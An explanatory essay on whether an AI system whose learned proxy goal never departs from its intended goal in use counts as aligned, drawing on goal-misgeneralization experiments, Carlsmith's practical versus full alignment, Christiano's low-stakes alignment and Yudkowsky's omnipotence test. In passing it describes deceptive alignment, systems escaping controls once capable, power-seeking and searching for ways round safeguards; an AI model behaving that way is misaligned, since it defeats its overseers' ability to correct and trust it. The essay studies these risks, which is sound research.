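# When an AI system's learned proxy never departs from the intended goal in actual use: does it count as aligned?

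## What it means for a proxy to match the intended goal in use

AI alignment is the field of research concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. This is difficult largely because engineers now train neural networks instead of writing goals into them directly. They choose a measure of success, run the network on many examples, and let a training algorithm adjust the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs score well. The trained system may behave well on those examples because it pursues the intended goal, the one its designers had in mind. Or it may act on a learned proxy, which is some other goal, or a mix of drives, that happened to produce the same good behaviour in training.

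Most research on learned proxies concerns failures in which conditions change, the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions, and the system follows the proxy. A harder question is whether the definition of "aligned" should include a system whose proxy calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in every situation the system will ever meet. Nobody would ever see such a system misbehave because it had the wrong goal.

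### How training can leave a proxy in place

Training acts on behaviour, and it reaches a system's goal only through behaviour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set this out for one kind of learned system, the kind that searches among possible actions for those that score well on some objective of its own. They call such a system a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The measure of success that the training algorithm uses is the base objective. If the mesa-optimizer always finds the best policy for its own objective, the two are related like this:

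θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters and π for a policy, a rule that turns inputs into actions. Training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. The policy comes from the mesa-objective, which does not appear in the first expression. Two systems that behave identically in training therefore get the same score, even if their mesa-objectives differ.

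Their example is a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds after it is pressed, in an environment with no other way to light the lamp. The base objective depends only on the lamp. A system that maximizes button presses and a system that maximizes lamp light will both press the button as often as they can. In training, the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, which is a clue to the right goal. But the clue doesn't affect which system is selected, because selection works on outputs and both systems produce the same ones.

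This also applies to systems that don't search. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out that, in learning systems generally, two settings of the parameters can both do well on the training data and still behave differently on later data. Which one training finds depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

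### The red-door system

The standard example comes from Hubinger and colleagues. An agent learns to navigate mazes, and in training all the doors happen to be red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. On those mazes, it is equivalent to an objective that gives 1 if the agent reaches something red and 0 otherwise. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for a blue door, or it might head just as reliably for the red objects.

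Experimenters have built mazes much like this. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where the path to the gem ran through the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test in a simpler maze, training over 1,000 agents across their experiments. Screens make yellow from red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either colour channel. Given a choice between a green line and the yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, although their training runs had differed only in the random seed. All had learned the same task, and a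 trained agent typically reached its target in about four steps, so watching them do that task would have given little hint of which agents would prefer the line and which the gem.

In both studies, the difference came to light because someone built a maze to reveal it. Suppose the agent never encounters such a maze in use. In the red-door system, the agent that learned to reach red objects works only in buildings where every door is red and nothing else is. The layouts may be new to it every day, but the red object it goes to is always a door, and its designers are satisfied.

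The proxy need not involve colour. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. In a house with no potted plants, and no other source of dust that is easier to collect than the dust on the floor, its proxy never departs from the intended goal, as with the red-door system.

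### Where the two goals come apart

An input is the information a system receives through its intended channels, such as a maze as a maze-running system sees it. A divergence is an input on which the learned proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. Three sets of inputs matter: those the system received in training, those it will receive in use (the deployment inputs), and all those it could receive. The third set contains the first two, which may overlap heavily or hardly at all.

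| Where the divergences lie | In the maze | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Among the training inputs | Some training doors are blue, or some red objects are not doors | Seeking red costs reward, so training pushes against the proxy |
| Outside training, but among the deployment inputs | Every training door is red; blue doors turn up in use | The system goes to red objects and its designers see it fail |
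| Outside both, among merely possible inputs | Every door it will ever meet is red, and nothing else is | No failure ever occurs |

The red-door system belongs in the bottom row, where deployment need not resemble training. A distribution shift is a change in the kinds of input a system receives or in how often it receives each kind. The red-door system can go through large shifts, such as bigger mazes, stranger wallpaper or poor light, but never one that separates doors from red things.

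In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define these cases mathematically. They call a single maze a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing, at cost C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible score on the true goal. α is the share of distinguishing levels in training and β is their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. On their account, the danger arises when α is near zero and β is near one.

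They prove that if training only gets within some margin ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, then a policy that fully pursues the proxy can pass training and then lose more than β × C on average in deployment. So a few divergences between the proxy and the goal in training don't guarantee that the system won't learn the proxy, though in practice they can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to run right and ignore the coin. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents ignored it much less often.

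β is exactly zero for the red-door system. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require α to be smaller than β, so this case falls outside their definition of a dangerous shift, and their theorem no longer guarantees a loss. Zero is a strong condition, because even if only one maze in a million held a blue door, a system that ran a billion mazes would meet about a thousand blue doors.

### Robust alignment and pseudo-alignment

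Hubinger and colleagues name two ways the maze agent could turn out. Robustly aligned mesa-optimizers have mesa-objectives that "robustly agree with the base objective across distributions". Pseudo-aligned ones have mesa-objectives that match the base objective on the data used in training so far, but "not robustly across possible future data", which could come from testing, from deployment or from more training.

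Strictly, these terms apply only to mesa-optimizers, and they compare the system's objective with the base objective, which may itself poorly capture what the designers want. (Closing that second gap is called outer alignment, and closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective is called inner alignment.) In the maze, the base objective rewards reaching doors, which is what the designers want, so "intended goal" can stand in for "base objective". The restriction to systems that search also matters little here. Shah and colleagues don't use it. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if it can be viewed as performing that task well there, whether or not the system represents the goal internally.

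The word "possible" is ambiguous. Read narrowly, possible future data are the data that testing, deployment and further training will in fact supply. None of these will give the red-door system data on which the two goals disagree, so on this reading it is hard to call the system pseudo-aligned. Read widely, possible data include anything that could come, such as a blue door, and the system is pseudo-aligned for its whole working life, however good its record.

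The text gives some support to each reading. Hubinger and colleagues write that for a pseudo-aligned system there will be environments where the objectives diverge, but they don't specify whether the system must ever encounter one. Their maze test supports the wide reading, since it concerns what the agent would do if someone put it among blue doors. Their reason for concern supports the other reading, because they worry about a system that competently does the wrong thing once it leaves its training conditions, which never happens with the red-door system. The wide reading is probably more natural, but it settles only what to call the system and leaves open whether a system with that label warrants the same worry.

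The related term "goal misgeneralization" clearly does not apply to the red-door system in use. A system misgeneralizes its goal when it keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues apply the term only when the system gets low reward in the new environment, and Shah and colleagues only when its behaviour there is inconsistent with the intended goal. The red-door system meets neither condition in use. Everything it does there is as consistent with "reach the door" as with "reach red objects". A system can therefore be pseudo-aligned, in the wide sense, without ever misgeneralizing.

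### Misaligned behaviour and plain incompetence

A system that never acts on a wrong goal can still make mistakes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) reserves "misaligned behaviour" for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. He contrasts this with a system that tries to make money on the stock market but misjudges a share price and loses money. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the cause was incompetence. Misaligned behaviour typically looks skilful. Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile chasing the wrong target, and incompetence to a nuclear plant melting down.

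If the red-door system takes a wrong turn in a dim corridor and runs out of time, that is incompetence, because the other turn would have served both its proxy and the intended goal. If it met a blue door and a red bucket and took the shortest path to the bucket, that would be misaligned behaviour. For this question, a perfect record can include any number of wrong turns, but no cases where the system pursues its proxy at the expense of the intended goal.

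Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and accumulated negative reward, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The two failures can also need different remedies. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a system that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. A better model of the world should reduce its mistakes, but if the model of reward is wrong, the same improvement could make things worse, because the system would plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

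The line between a wrong goal and a lack of capability is not sharp. Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous account of when to blame the objective, and doubts that the distinction will always be deep. An agent that walks past a blue door in the maze may be indifferent to blue doors, or it may fail to recognize them. Shah and colleagues provisionally propose that a system has a capability in some setting if a little further tuning would bring it out. By that test, an agent that learned to approach blue doors after brief retraining already had the skill, and the fault was in its goal. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced their agents' apparent preferences largely to the colour channel through which each had learned to detect its target, and one could describe such an agent as having either the wrong goal or poor eyesight. The red-door system is a clear case only because we stipulate that it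 seeks red objects.

### A coincidence, and the question it leaves

A system with the wrong goal may also behave well in order to deceive. In what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the system works out the base objective and pursues it for the time being so that training will leave its own objective alone, while looking for signs that the threat of modification has passed. Its good conduct depends on what it believes about its overseers. The red-door system has no such beliefs and is not hiding anything. It goes to red objects for the same reason in training and in use. Its goal matches its designers' goal because of the buildings it is used in, which it did not choose, whether the designers restricted it to those buildings on purpose or were lucky.

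Whether such a system counts as aligned depends on which test we use. If the test covers only the inputs the system will actually receive, it passes and has what Carlsmith calls practical alignment. If the test covers every input that the basic physical conditions of the universe allow, it fails, because those inputs include a blue door, and it lacks what he calls full alignment. The researcher Paul Christiano calls a system intent aligned when it is trying to do what its principal wants. By that test, the system fails even in a building full of red doors, because it is trying to reach something red.

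## The case for judging a system by the situations it actually meets

The red-door system passes the test of practical alignment, and on one view this is the only test that ultimately matters. The argument is that people worry about learned proxies because a wrong goal can lead to harmful actions, but a system acts only in the situations it meets.

### Full and practical alignment

In his report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned only if it would not act on a wrong goal in response to any physically possible input. A nuclear bomb, an asteroid ten kilometres across and a bolt of lightning could all hit the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, and he counts even that as physically possible. The definition excludes only impossible situations, such as a change in the laws of physics.

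Full alignment is less demanding in other respects. Editing a system's parameters doesn't count as giving it an input, so it doesn't matter what the system would do afterwards. Carlsmith compares this to a soldier, who can be loyal even if arbitrary brain surgery would make him disloyal. Carlsmith also considers how the system behaves with the abilities it actually has, rather than with unlimited power, as in the "omnipotence test". The system doesn't have to share its designers' values either. A house-cleaning robot could be fully aligned while knowing nothing about its owner's politics, if it shuts itself down or calls for a person when something unfamiliar turns up.

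Full alignment guarantees practical alignment, which means alignment on the inputs a system will actually receive. The guarantee holds even if no one can predict or control those inputs. Carlsmith therefore thinks full alignment is very desirable, and he sees it as a red flag about a project if a system's objectives would lead it to harm people in some physically possible circumstances. He still puts practical alignment first: "Ultimately, though, it's practical alignment that we care about." On this view, full alignment is a kind of insurance against unexpected inputs, and someone who knew for certain which inputs were coming would gain nothing from it.

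Another reason to focus on actual inputs is that designers' intentions don't cover every possible input. Carlsmith notes that there may be no answer to whether designers intended a robot to react in a certain way to an asteroid impact, because they never considered asteroids. He suggests that one might ask instead whether they would have wanted the behaviour. Similarly, if the designers of the maze agent never thought about murals, it's unclear what the intended goal requires when the agent sees a mural of a door, and so whether the proxy departs from that goal. When an input actually occurs, the designers can at least look at what the system did and decide whether they wanted it.

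### Making a goal safe on some inputs, and keeping to them

Carlsmith divides practical alignment into two tasks. The designers must make the system's objectives safe on some set of inputs, X, and they or others must keep the inputs it receives within X. He states this for power-seeking, by which he means a system's active efforts to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. A system that runs an electricity grid and cuts off one town during certain storms because of a flaw in its objectives is misaligned, but it isn't seeking power.

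The same scheme works for misaligned behaviour in general. Let D be the set of deployment inputs and M the set of all possible inputs on which the system would pursue a wrong goal. Full alignment requires M to be empty, while practical alignment requires only that D and M have no members in common. To achieve practical alignment, the designers look for a set X that contains all of D and none of M.

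For the red-door system, X is the set of mazes in which every door is red and nothing else is. The designers could enlarge X by retraining the system with blue doors, or they could leave the system unchanged and control the buildings it is used in. Repainting a blue door red does as much for the system's practical alignment as teaching it about blue doors. The larger X is, the less the designers have to restrict the inputs, and if X contains every possible input, they don't have to restrict them at all.

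Carlsmith surveys several ways to match a system to the situations it will meet. Designers might give it short-term objectives, because power takes time to acquire and use. They might build a specialist that is good at one kind of science but poor at hacking or persuasion, which would be much less dangerous and might be about as useful for curing cancer. Or they might limit what the system can do, such as by running it on a computer without internet access. People already deal with each other this way. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The arrangement works because Bob gets paid, has no access to the company's bank account and would face legal trouble if he stole. Nobody first checks that Bob would behave well if he could take money from the account undetected. But the arrangement depends on Bob's abilities, and if he turns out to be a better hacker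 than his employer thought, he may have options his employer didn't think he had.

### Imperfect somewhere, or catastrophic where it matters

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training AI with anything like current methods leads to disaster. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) reconstructs their argument roughly as follows. Training produces a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward. A system with such drives most wants a world that humans would find worthless. A superintelligent system could take over the world to get what it most wants, so it would.

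Carlsmith finds the claim about strange drives plausible. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that little of value would be left if a powerful system pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal hard enough. But he doesn't think anyone should be building a system fit to rule the world. He wants AI systems that follow instructions safely, which means turning down opportunities to do things like resist shutdown or seize resources. For that, he argues, on the dangerous inputs the system will actually receive, its strange drives need only lead it to follow instructions or to do something else that isn't catastrophic, such as behaving very oddly without trying to gain power.

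This exposes a gap in the argument for disaster. If a system has strange drives, it will behave strangely on some possible inputs, so M is not empty. But disaster also requires that some of those inputs actually occur and that the system's behaviour on them is catastrophic. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to establish either. They do argue that a much more intelligent system would constantly find itself in situations unlike its training. That is a claim about which inputs will occur, so they accept that actual inputs are what matter and disagree only about what those inputs will be.

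Carlsmith first defined practical alignment as allowing no misaligned behaviour on deployment inputs. Here he loosens the standard slightly and tolerates some misaligned behaviour if it is harmless. The red-door system meets the stricter version.

Carlsmith's main analogy is with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. People can design pictures, known as adversarial examples, that a classifier mislabels but no human would. A classifier therefore doesn't identify cats in quite the way people do. Yet it may label real photographs reliably, including kinds that were not in its training data. Carlsmith compares two tasks. In the first, a system identifies which of several pictures show cats and chooses one of them. In the second, it identifies which of several possible actions fit a common-sense reading of its instructions and chooses one of them. If the training data are accurate and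 the system isn't deceiving anyone, he sees no reason in principle why good performance should carry over to new cases much less well in the second task.

The analogy shows that a system can use a concept differently from people and still be reliable enough to use. It is little evidence of how reliable an AI agent will be, and Carlsmith says that the required standard is radically higher when a system might destroy the world. A commenter on his essay objected that a system whose only goal is to maximize its reward will predictably behave well while it can't escape its controls and misbehave once it is clever enough to get out, so its good record on earlier inputs is no reassurance about later ones. This is a fair objection to using the record to predict behavior. It doesn't undermine the definition, because a system that will one day escape its controls and misbehave is not practically aligned.

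Carlsmith's other example concerns two AI systems that are alike except that one cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept. Schmonesty leads to honest behaviour throughout training and testing, without any deception, but departs from honesty in certain cases. The honest system is safe partly because it won't lie even when a lie would bring it power. The schmonest system is unsafe only if the two concepts lead to different behaviour in cases that arise and that matter. They overlapped well enough in training and may continue to do so afterwards.

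Carlsmith points out that people differ in the same way. Bob and Sally both care a great deal about honesty and agree about nearly all everyday cases, but they disagree about some far-fetched ones. If you trust Sally to be honest in some unusual situation, you shouldn't assume that Bob would be dishonest there merely because his idea of honesty differs slightly from hers, although the difference is a reason to be less sure of him. If alignment required agreement on every possible input, hardly any two people would count as aligned with each other. A defender of this stricter test can answer that an AI system may differ from Bob and Sally far more than they differ from each other. Carlsmith grants that this is a matter of degree, and that nobody has yet shown how much difference is too much.

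The red-door system's proxy is less reassuring than schmonesty. Honesty and schmonesty are similar concepts, so it's reasonable to hope that they will agree in a new situation. Being red has nothing to do with being a door, so there would be no reason to expect the two to coincide in a building with different paint. If the deployment inputs are fixed, this doesn't affect whether the system is practically aligned, but it matters a lot for how much one should rely on color to identify doors.

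### Why a filter tolerates more error than a maximum

How much a small error in a concept matters depends on how the system uses the concept. A classifier needs a fairly good concept of a cat to recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs. It would probably need a much better one to produce the most cat-like image possible, because it would be searching for the highest-scoring image, and an image could score highest because of a mistake in the scoring. Carlsmith thinks that rules against certain actions are more like recognizing cats. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest thing she could say.

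Suppose a system approves 1,000 options, ten of which it should have rejected. If it chooses among them for reasons unrelated to those errors, it will pick a bad one about 1% of the time. If it instead scores every option and takes the highest, and one of the ten bad options has a score inflated above all the others, it will pick that option every time.

The 1% figure assumes that the system's other reasons are unrelated to the errors, but often they are related. If a system is told to make as much money as possible without lying, the most profitable approved option may well be a deception that its idea of lying doesn't cover. Alignment researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour, because a system blocked from one option takes the most similar option still open. Carlsmith counts it among the biggest difficulties for his approach, but he adds that it would arise even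 for a system with a perfectly human idea of lying, so it isn't specific to proxies. It does show that a filter tolerates error best when the system's other goals give it little reason to exploit the errors.

Carlsmith also considers a system that does try to take the most honest action available. Small differences between honesty and schmonesty might then lead to quite different choices, but he says neither choice need involve taking over the world. Power is useful for bringing about long-term outcomes, and trying to make one's present action as honest as possible gives no general reason to seek it. He notes well-known, if underdeveloped, arguments that a slightly wrong long-term goal leads to a worthless future. He has not seen a similar argument that slightly wrong rules of conduct, which produced the same behaviour in training as the right ones, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab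 for power.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner makes a related argument against training approaches that rely on "robust grading", a procedure for scoring plans that holds up however hard a system searches for flaws in it. He calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". His example is an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks a plan will produce. Such an agent cares about high scores rather than diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that the person would overrate. If a system isn't searching for high scores, an error in scoring a plan that nobody ever considers does no damage. Turner thinks it is easy to describe plausible ways of training a system that don't need a robust grader.

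Turner is writing about how to design training, so he supports the practical test only indirectly. The same worry can also apply to an agent that wants diamonds themselves, since it might have a slightly wrong idea of what a diamond is. But another of Turner's examples bears directly on actual inputs. A man is kind everywhere except in one particular holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he isn't already in the house and knows this about himself, he will stay away and try to get rid of the trait. His good motives help keep him in situations where he behaves well. The red-door system, by contrast, doesn't know that a blue door would be a problem, so other people have to keep it away from blue doors.

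### Where any one mistake is cheap

In many uses, the proxy could even depart from the goal a few times without much harm. Christiano, in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period that is long compared with the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Designers can then train on the decisions that come up, without having to anticipate the difficult ones. If blue doors appear, the maze-running system heads for red buckets until its designers have retrained it on the new mazes, and the total harm is small.

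Christiano makes this precise. Suppose the system takes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the designers can retrain the system on what has happened. The aim is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most some constant times

ρ × k × √T

The square root of T grows more slowly than T, so the limit on average loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and a constant of 1, the limit on total loss is 1,000 over ten thousand decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision.

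The derivation shows why only actual inputs enter into it. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the future if the system produces output y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. Write y_t for what the system really does at that step and y*_t for what an aligned system would do. Doing y_t and being aligned afterwards amounts to arriving at step t + 1 and being aligned from there, so U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}). When one adds up the losses, the intermediate values cancel, and the total comes to

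Σ_t [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

This sum has one term for each decision the system faced and none for inputs it never received. The red-door system's goal contributes nothing to any term, so only its wrong turns add to the sum.

Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for the standard training method when the loss function is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley. But the loss functions of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect a similar bound for them. He proposes the low-stakes case as a simpler problem to work on first, and does not claim that the real world is like it. If a single decision could let a system seize control, ρ is as large as everything at stake and the bound is worthless. Low-stakes decisions can also add up to a disaster. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen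 in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still go badly wrong there if people didn't understand what the pieces were for.

### Stated operating domains

Engineers routinely judge a machine by how it performs under specified conditions. Developers of self-driving vehicles specify an operational design domain, which lists the roads, speeds, weather and times of day the system is designed for. A driverless taxi might serve only the mapped streets of one city and stop running in heavy snow. Its developers have to make a case that it is safe on those streets, but they don't have to show that it could drive safely everywhere else. Medical regulators similarly authorize a device for an intended use. Some pacemakers are labeled "MR Conditional", which means the patient can safely have a magnetic resonance scan under conditions the manufacturer lists, including the strength of the scanner's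 magnet. The same pacemaker might be dangerous in a stronger magnet, so doctors check the scanner first, but they don't consider the pacemaker defective.

This is good support for judging a system relative to a set of inputs, but the set differs slightly from the one in Carlsmith's definition. A stated domain includes situations that could arise but never do. If the domain covers city streets in the rain, the taxi has to be able to brake for a child who runs out from behind a parked van, even if no child ever does. Engineers also plan for the edge of the domain. A highly automated vehicle should detect when it is about to leave its domain and come to a safe stop. The red-door system would do neither, so an engineer who wanted to certify it would have to add a way to detect blue doors or have someone inspect the buildings.

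### Which inputs count?

Carlsmith acknowledges that practical alignment is relative to a set of inputs, and in his later essay he says that the safety he cares about is relative to a particular environment and level of capability. The phrase "inputs it will in fact receive" leaves several things open about which inputs count.

One question is whether test inputs should count. Suppose two identical red-door systems are deployed in identical buildings, but an inspector first puts one of them in a laboratory maze with a blue door, and it goes to a red bucket instead. Read literally, the definition makes this system practically misaligned and its untested twin practically aligned, although the inspector changed nothing about either. A developer could also keep a system classified as practically aligned by refusing to test it. For a maze-runner, we can avoid these problems by counting only deployment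 inputs and treating the laboratory result as evidence of what both systems would do elsewhere. But a more capable system could do real damage from inside a test, so a test input should count if the system's behaviour during the test can have serious consequences.

Time raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the red-door system works perfectly for ten years and meets its first blue door in the eleventh. If the relevant inputs are all those it will ever receive, it was never practically aligned, even in its first year, when nobody could have known. We can avoid this odd result by specifying a period and saying that the system was practically aligned for ten years, just as engineers give a component a service life. However, that judgment gives no assurance about the eleventh year.

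Developers can run the same trained network in many places at once, which makes it more likely that some copy will meet a rare situation. Suppose one maze in a million has a blue door, and 10,000 copies of the red-door system run 1,000 mazes each. Each copy has about a 0.1% chance of meeting a blue door, but across all ten million mazes there will be about ten blue doors on average. The network will almost certainly fail somewhere, even though nearly every copy will have a perfect record. A buyer of one copy may reasonably care only about that copy's inputs, but the developer chose the parameters for every copy and so has to consider all their inputs together.

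Practical alignment and full alignment both have trivial cases. A system that is never switched on receives no inputs, so it shows no misaligned behaviour on any of them and is practically aligned, whatever its goal. A program that does nothing in response to any input never acts on a wrong goal, so it is fully aligned. It seems absurd to call a machine aligned because it is never used, but both definitions only rule out a kind of bad behaviour, and neither requires a system to be useful. Carlsmith's later goal of systems that safely follow instructions does require this, since a system that is never switched on follows no instructions.

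Judging a system by a stated domain handles the cupboard case more directly. We can ask how the unused system would behave in the mazes it was built for, and if it would fail in them, it isn't aligned for that domain. The twins get the same verdict, because they have the same domain and would behave the same way throughout it. This standard also distinguishes good management from good luck. A system that happened never to meet a blue door in a city full of them had a perfect record, but it wasn't safe for use across that city's buildings.

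A developer could make any system count as aligned by defining its domain as "all the mazes in which it does what we want." A domain is therefore useful only if it is described in advance and in terms that someone can check without consulting the system. "Every door is red and nothing else is" meets that condition, because a person can walk through the building and look.

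## The case for judging a system by every situation it could meet

A driverless taxi has to be able to brake for a child on a wet street, even if no child ever runs out. Some researchers extend this reasoning to conditions nobody expects. They hold that a divergence between the proxy and the intended goal is a defect as soon as training produces it, whether or not anything ever triggers it. By that standard, the red-door system is faulty even if it is only used in a building full of red doors and never makes a mistake.

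### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of this view in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a short entry last updated in 2016. He supposes that an AI system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the result would be bad, he argues, its programmers have written something that in a sense wanted to hurt them and lacked only the knowledge and power to do it. He asks why they didn't write a different program.

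He proposes that if programmers can predict that an AI agent meant to act in the real world might act destructively with unlimited power, they should treat that as a bug. An agent can pass this test by staying aligned, by causing no catastrophe, or by failing safely, for instance by pausing to ask its user what to do. The test covers changes in what a system knows and can do, whereas the definition of full alignment covers only changes in its inputs.

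Under Yudkowsky's policy, a proxy fails only if pursuing it with enough power would do serious damage. The red-door system's result therefore depends on whether its goal is to reach one red object per maze or as many as possible. If the goal is one, then with unlimited power it would reach one and stop, which would not be catastrophic, so it arguably passes despite having the wrong goal. If the goal is as many as possible, then with unlimited power it might turn everything within reach into red objects, so it fails badly. If every run ends at the first door, the two versions behave identically in use, and their behavior doesn't show which goal the system has.

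### What a rare failure reveals

Yudkowsky defends the policy by comparing it with rocket software. Suppose NASA found that its code would crash and make a rocket's engines explode if four planets lined up. He thinks its engineers would call this a major bug even if the planets weren't due to line up for a hundred years, because correct code wouldn't blow up the rocket under any arrangement of the planets. *AI safety mindset*, a companion entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, has a version with a space probe and seven planets.

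Part of the argument is that if code fails under one rare set of conditions, the programmers have probably mishandled some general case, and the rare conditions merely expose the mistake. The companion entry gives the example of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. Its developers treat any bug that causes a crash as a security flaw, however unusual the trigger, because the crash shows that the code doesn't stay within its intended limits.

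Aircraft engineers have met a fault much like the one in Yudkowsky's story. The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2015), warned that a Boeing 787 powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current power, which could lead to loss of control. A counter in the generator control units would overflow, and all the units would go into failsafe mode at once. Boeing had found the problem in laboratory testing, according to HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*. The 248-day limit may come from a common type of counter that runs out of room at 2³¹, since 2³¹ hundredths of a second is about 248.6 days. If so, the underlying error was a general failure to plan for a full counter and had nothing to do with flying.

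The FAA first ordered airlines to switch the aircraft's power off periodically. Three years later, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required them to install new software instead. In Carlsmith's terms, the power-downs kept the aircraft's inputs within a safe set, and the new software made that set larger.

NASA has been more tolerant than Yudkowsky's story suggests. The space shuttle's computers could not handle a change of year in flight. The orbiter's master timing unit went back to day 1 after day 365 (Jarrett, *Year End Rollover (YERO) STS-116 Impacts*, NASA slides, 2006), but the computers would have treated 1 January 2007 as day 366 of 2006 (Nextgov, *Shuttle's clock could mean bad time for space program*, 2006). NASA avoided the problem by not flying over the New Year. As of late 2006, it had never had a shuttle in space on 31 December or 1 January (Fox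 News, *Shuttle Discovery Moved to Launch Pad, NASA Worries About Computer Glitch*).

A NASA spokesman told Nextgov that this was not a safety-of-flight issue, since the crew could reset the computers in four to six hours. A Boeing spokesman added that every software change meant a costly recertification. By then NASA was trying to finish the space station before the shuttle's retirement, then planned for 2010, and had less freedom to choose its dates. It moved to change the software in early 2007, as Bergin (2007) reported in *NASA solves YERO problem for shuttle*. Shuttle manager Wayne Hale described the changes as fairly simple.

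In both cases, the response depended on the harm the fault could do. NASA planned around a clock problem for decades, while the FAA intervened over a possible blackout in flight. Arbital similarly allows that a programmer might reasonably wait for a customer to complain before fixing a rare bug in an ordinary word processor, but not in software for a reactor's control rods. These are all faults of competence rather than of goals, so they support only the general reasoning about rare triggers.

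That reasoning is a good diagnosis of the red-door system. If the system ignores a blue door, it has learned nothing about doors and would ignore green and white ones too. The diagnosis is useful because it predicts other failures. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a maze-runner seeks red things rather than doors, and a 5% chance that its next building has a door of another colour. She puts the risk of failure there at 0.5%. Then she tests the system with a blue door in a laboratory, and it heads for a red bucket. She is now almost sure that it seeks red, so her estimate of the risk rises to about 5%. But if she knew that every door in the next building was red and nothing else was, the risk would be zero both before and after the test. We have stipulated that the red-door system meets only such buildings in use, so the diagnosis is correct but predicts no failures there.

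One commenter on *AI safety mindset* questioned whether its comparison with computer security covers learned proxies. Programmers who build a system to maximize X should expect it to find ways of maximizing X that they overlooked, much as an attacker finds overlooked holes. Training a system for X and getting one that pursues Y, which merely correlated with X in training, is a different problem. The commenter accepted that it is real but saw no defence of the claim that it resembles a security problem. The reply was that an advanced system pursuing Y might pose as one pursuing X, and that programmers who fix the divergences they have found still don't know how many are left. The red-door system isn't posing as anything, so only the second point applies to it.

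### Safety that rests on a guess

Yudkowsky also argues that safety shouldn't depend on guesses about what a system will know or be able to do. People can't be very confident about how quickly an advanced system might gain abilities, or about which facts it could never work out. For example, a plan for programmers to press a pause button when they see an unexpected gain in power works only if such gains come slowly enough for people to react. Yudkowsky would rather have the system detect any new ability that nobody has approved and pause until someone approves it. Similarly, he prefers a system that chooses only from approved kinds of plan to one that avoids a list of forbidden plans. If many new options suddenly open up, a system relying on the forbidden list may take a harmful one that nobody thought to include, while a system limited to approved plans ignores the new options until its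 users approve them.

Physical barriers still have a place in this scheme as a second line of defence. Programmers might put the hardware in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case a system that should not want to contact the outside world starts wanting to. Yudkowsky objects to relying on the cage first. He regards it as a bug if a system even searches for a way round its safeguards, including when the search is bound to fail, because the programmers are then using computing power on an attempt to harm them. *AI safety mindset* adds that an agent that prefers some unacceptable situation may look for ways to bring it about. In that case, its designers can't assume the situation will stay unlikely.

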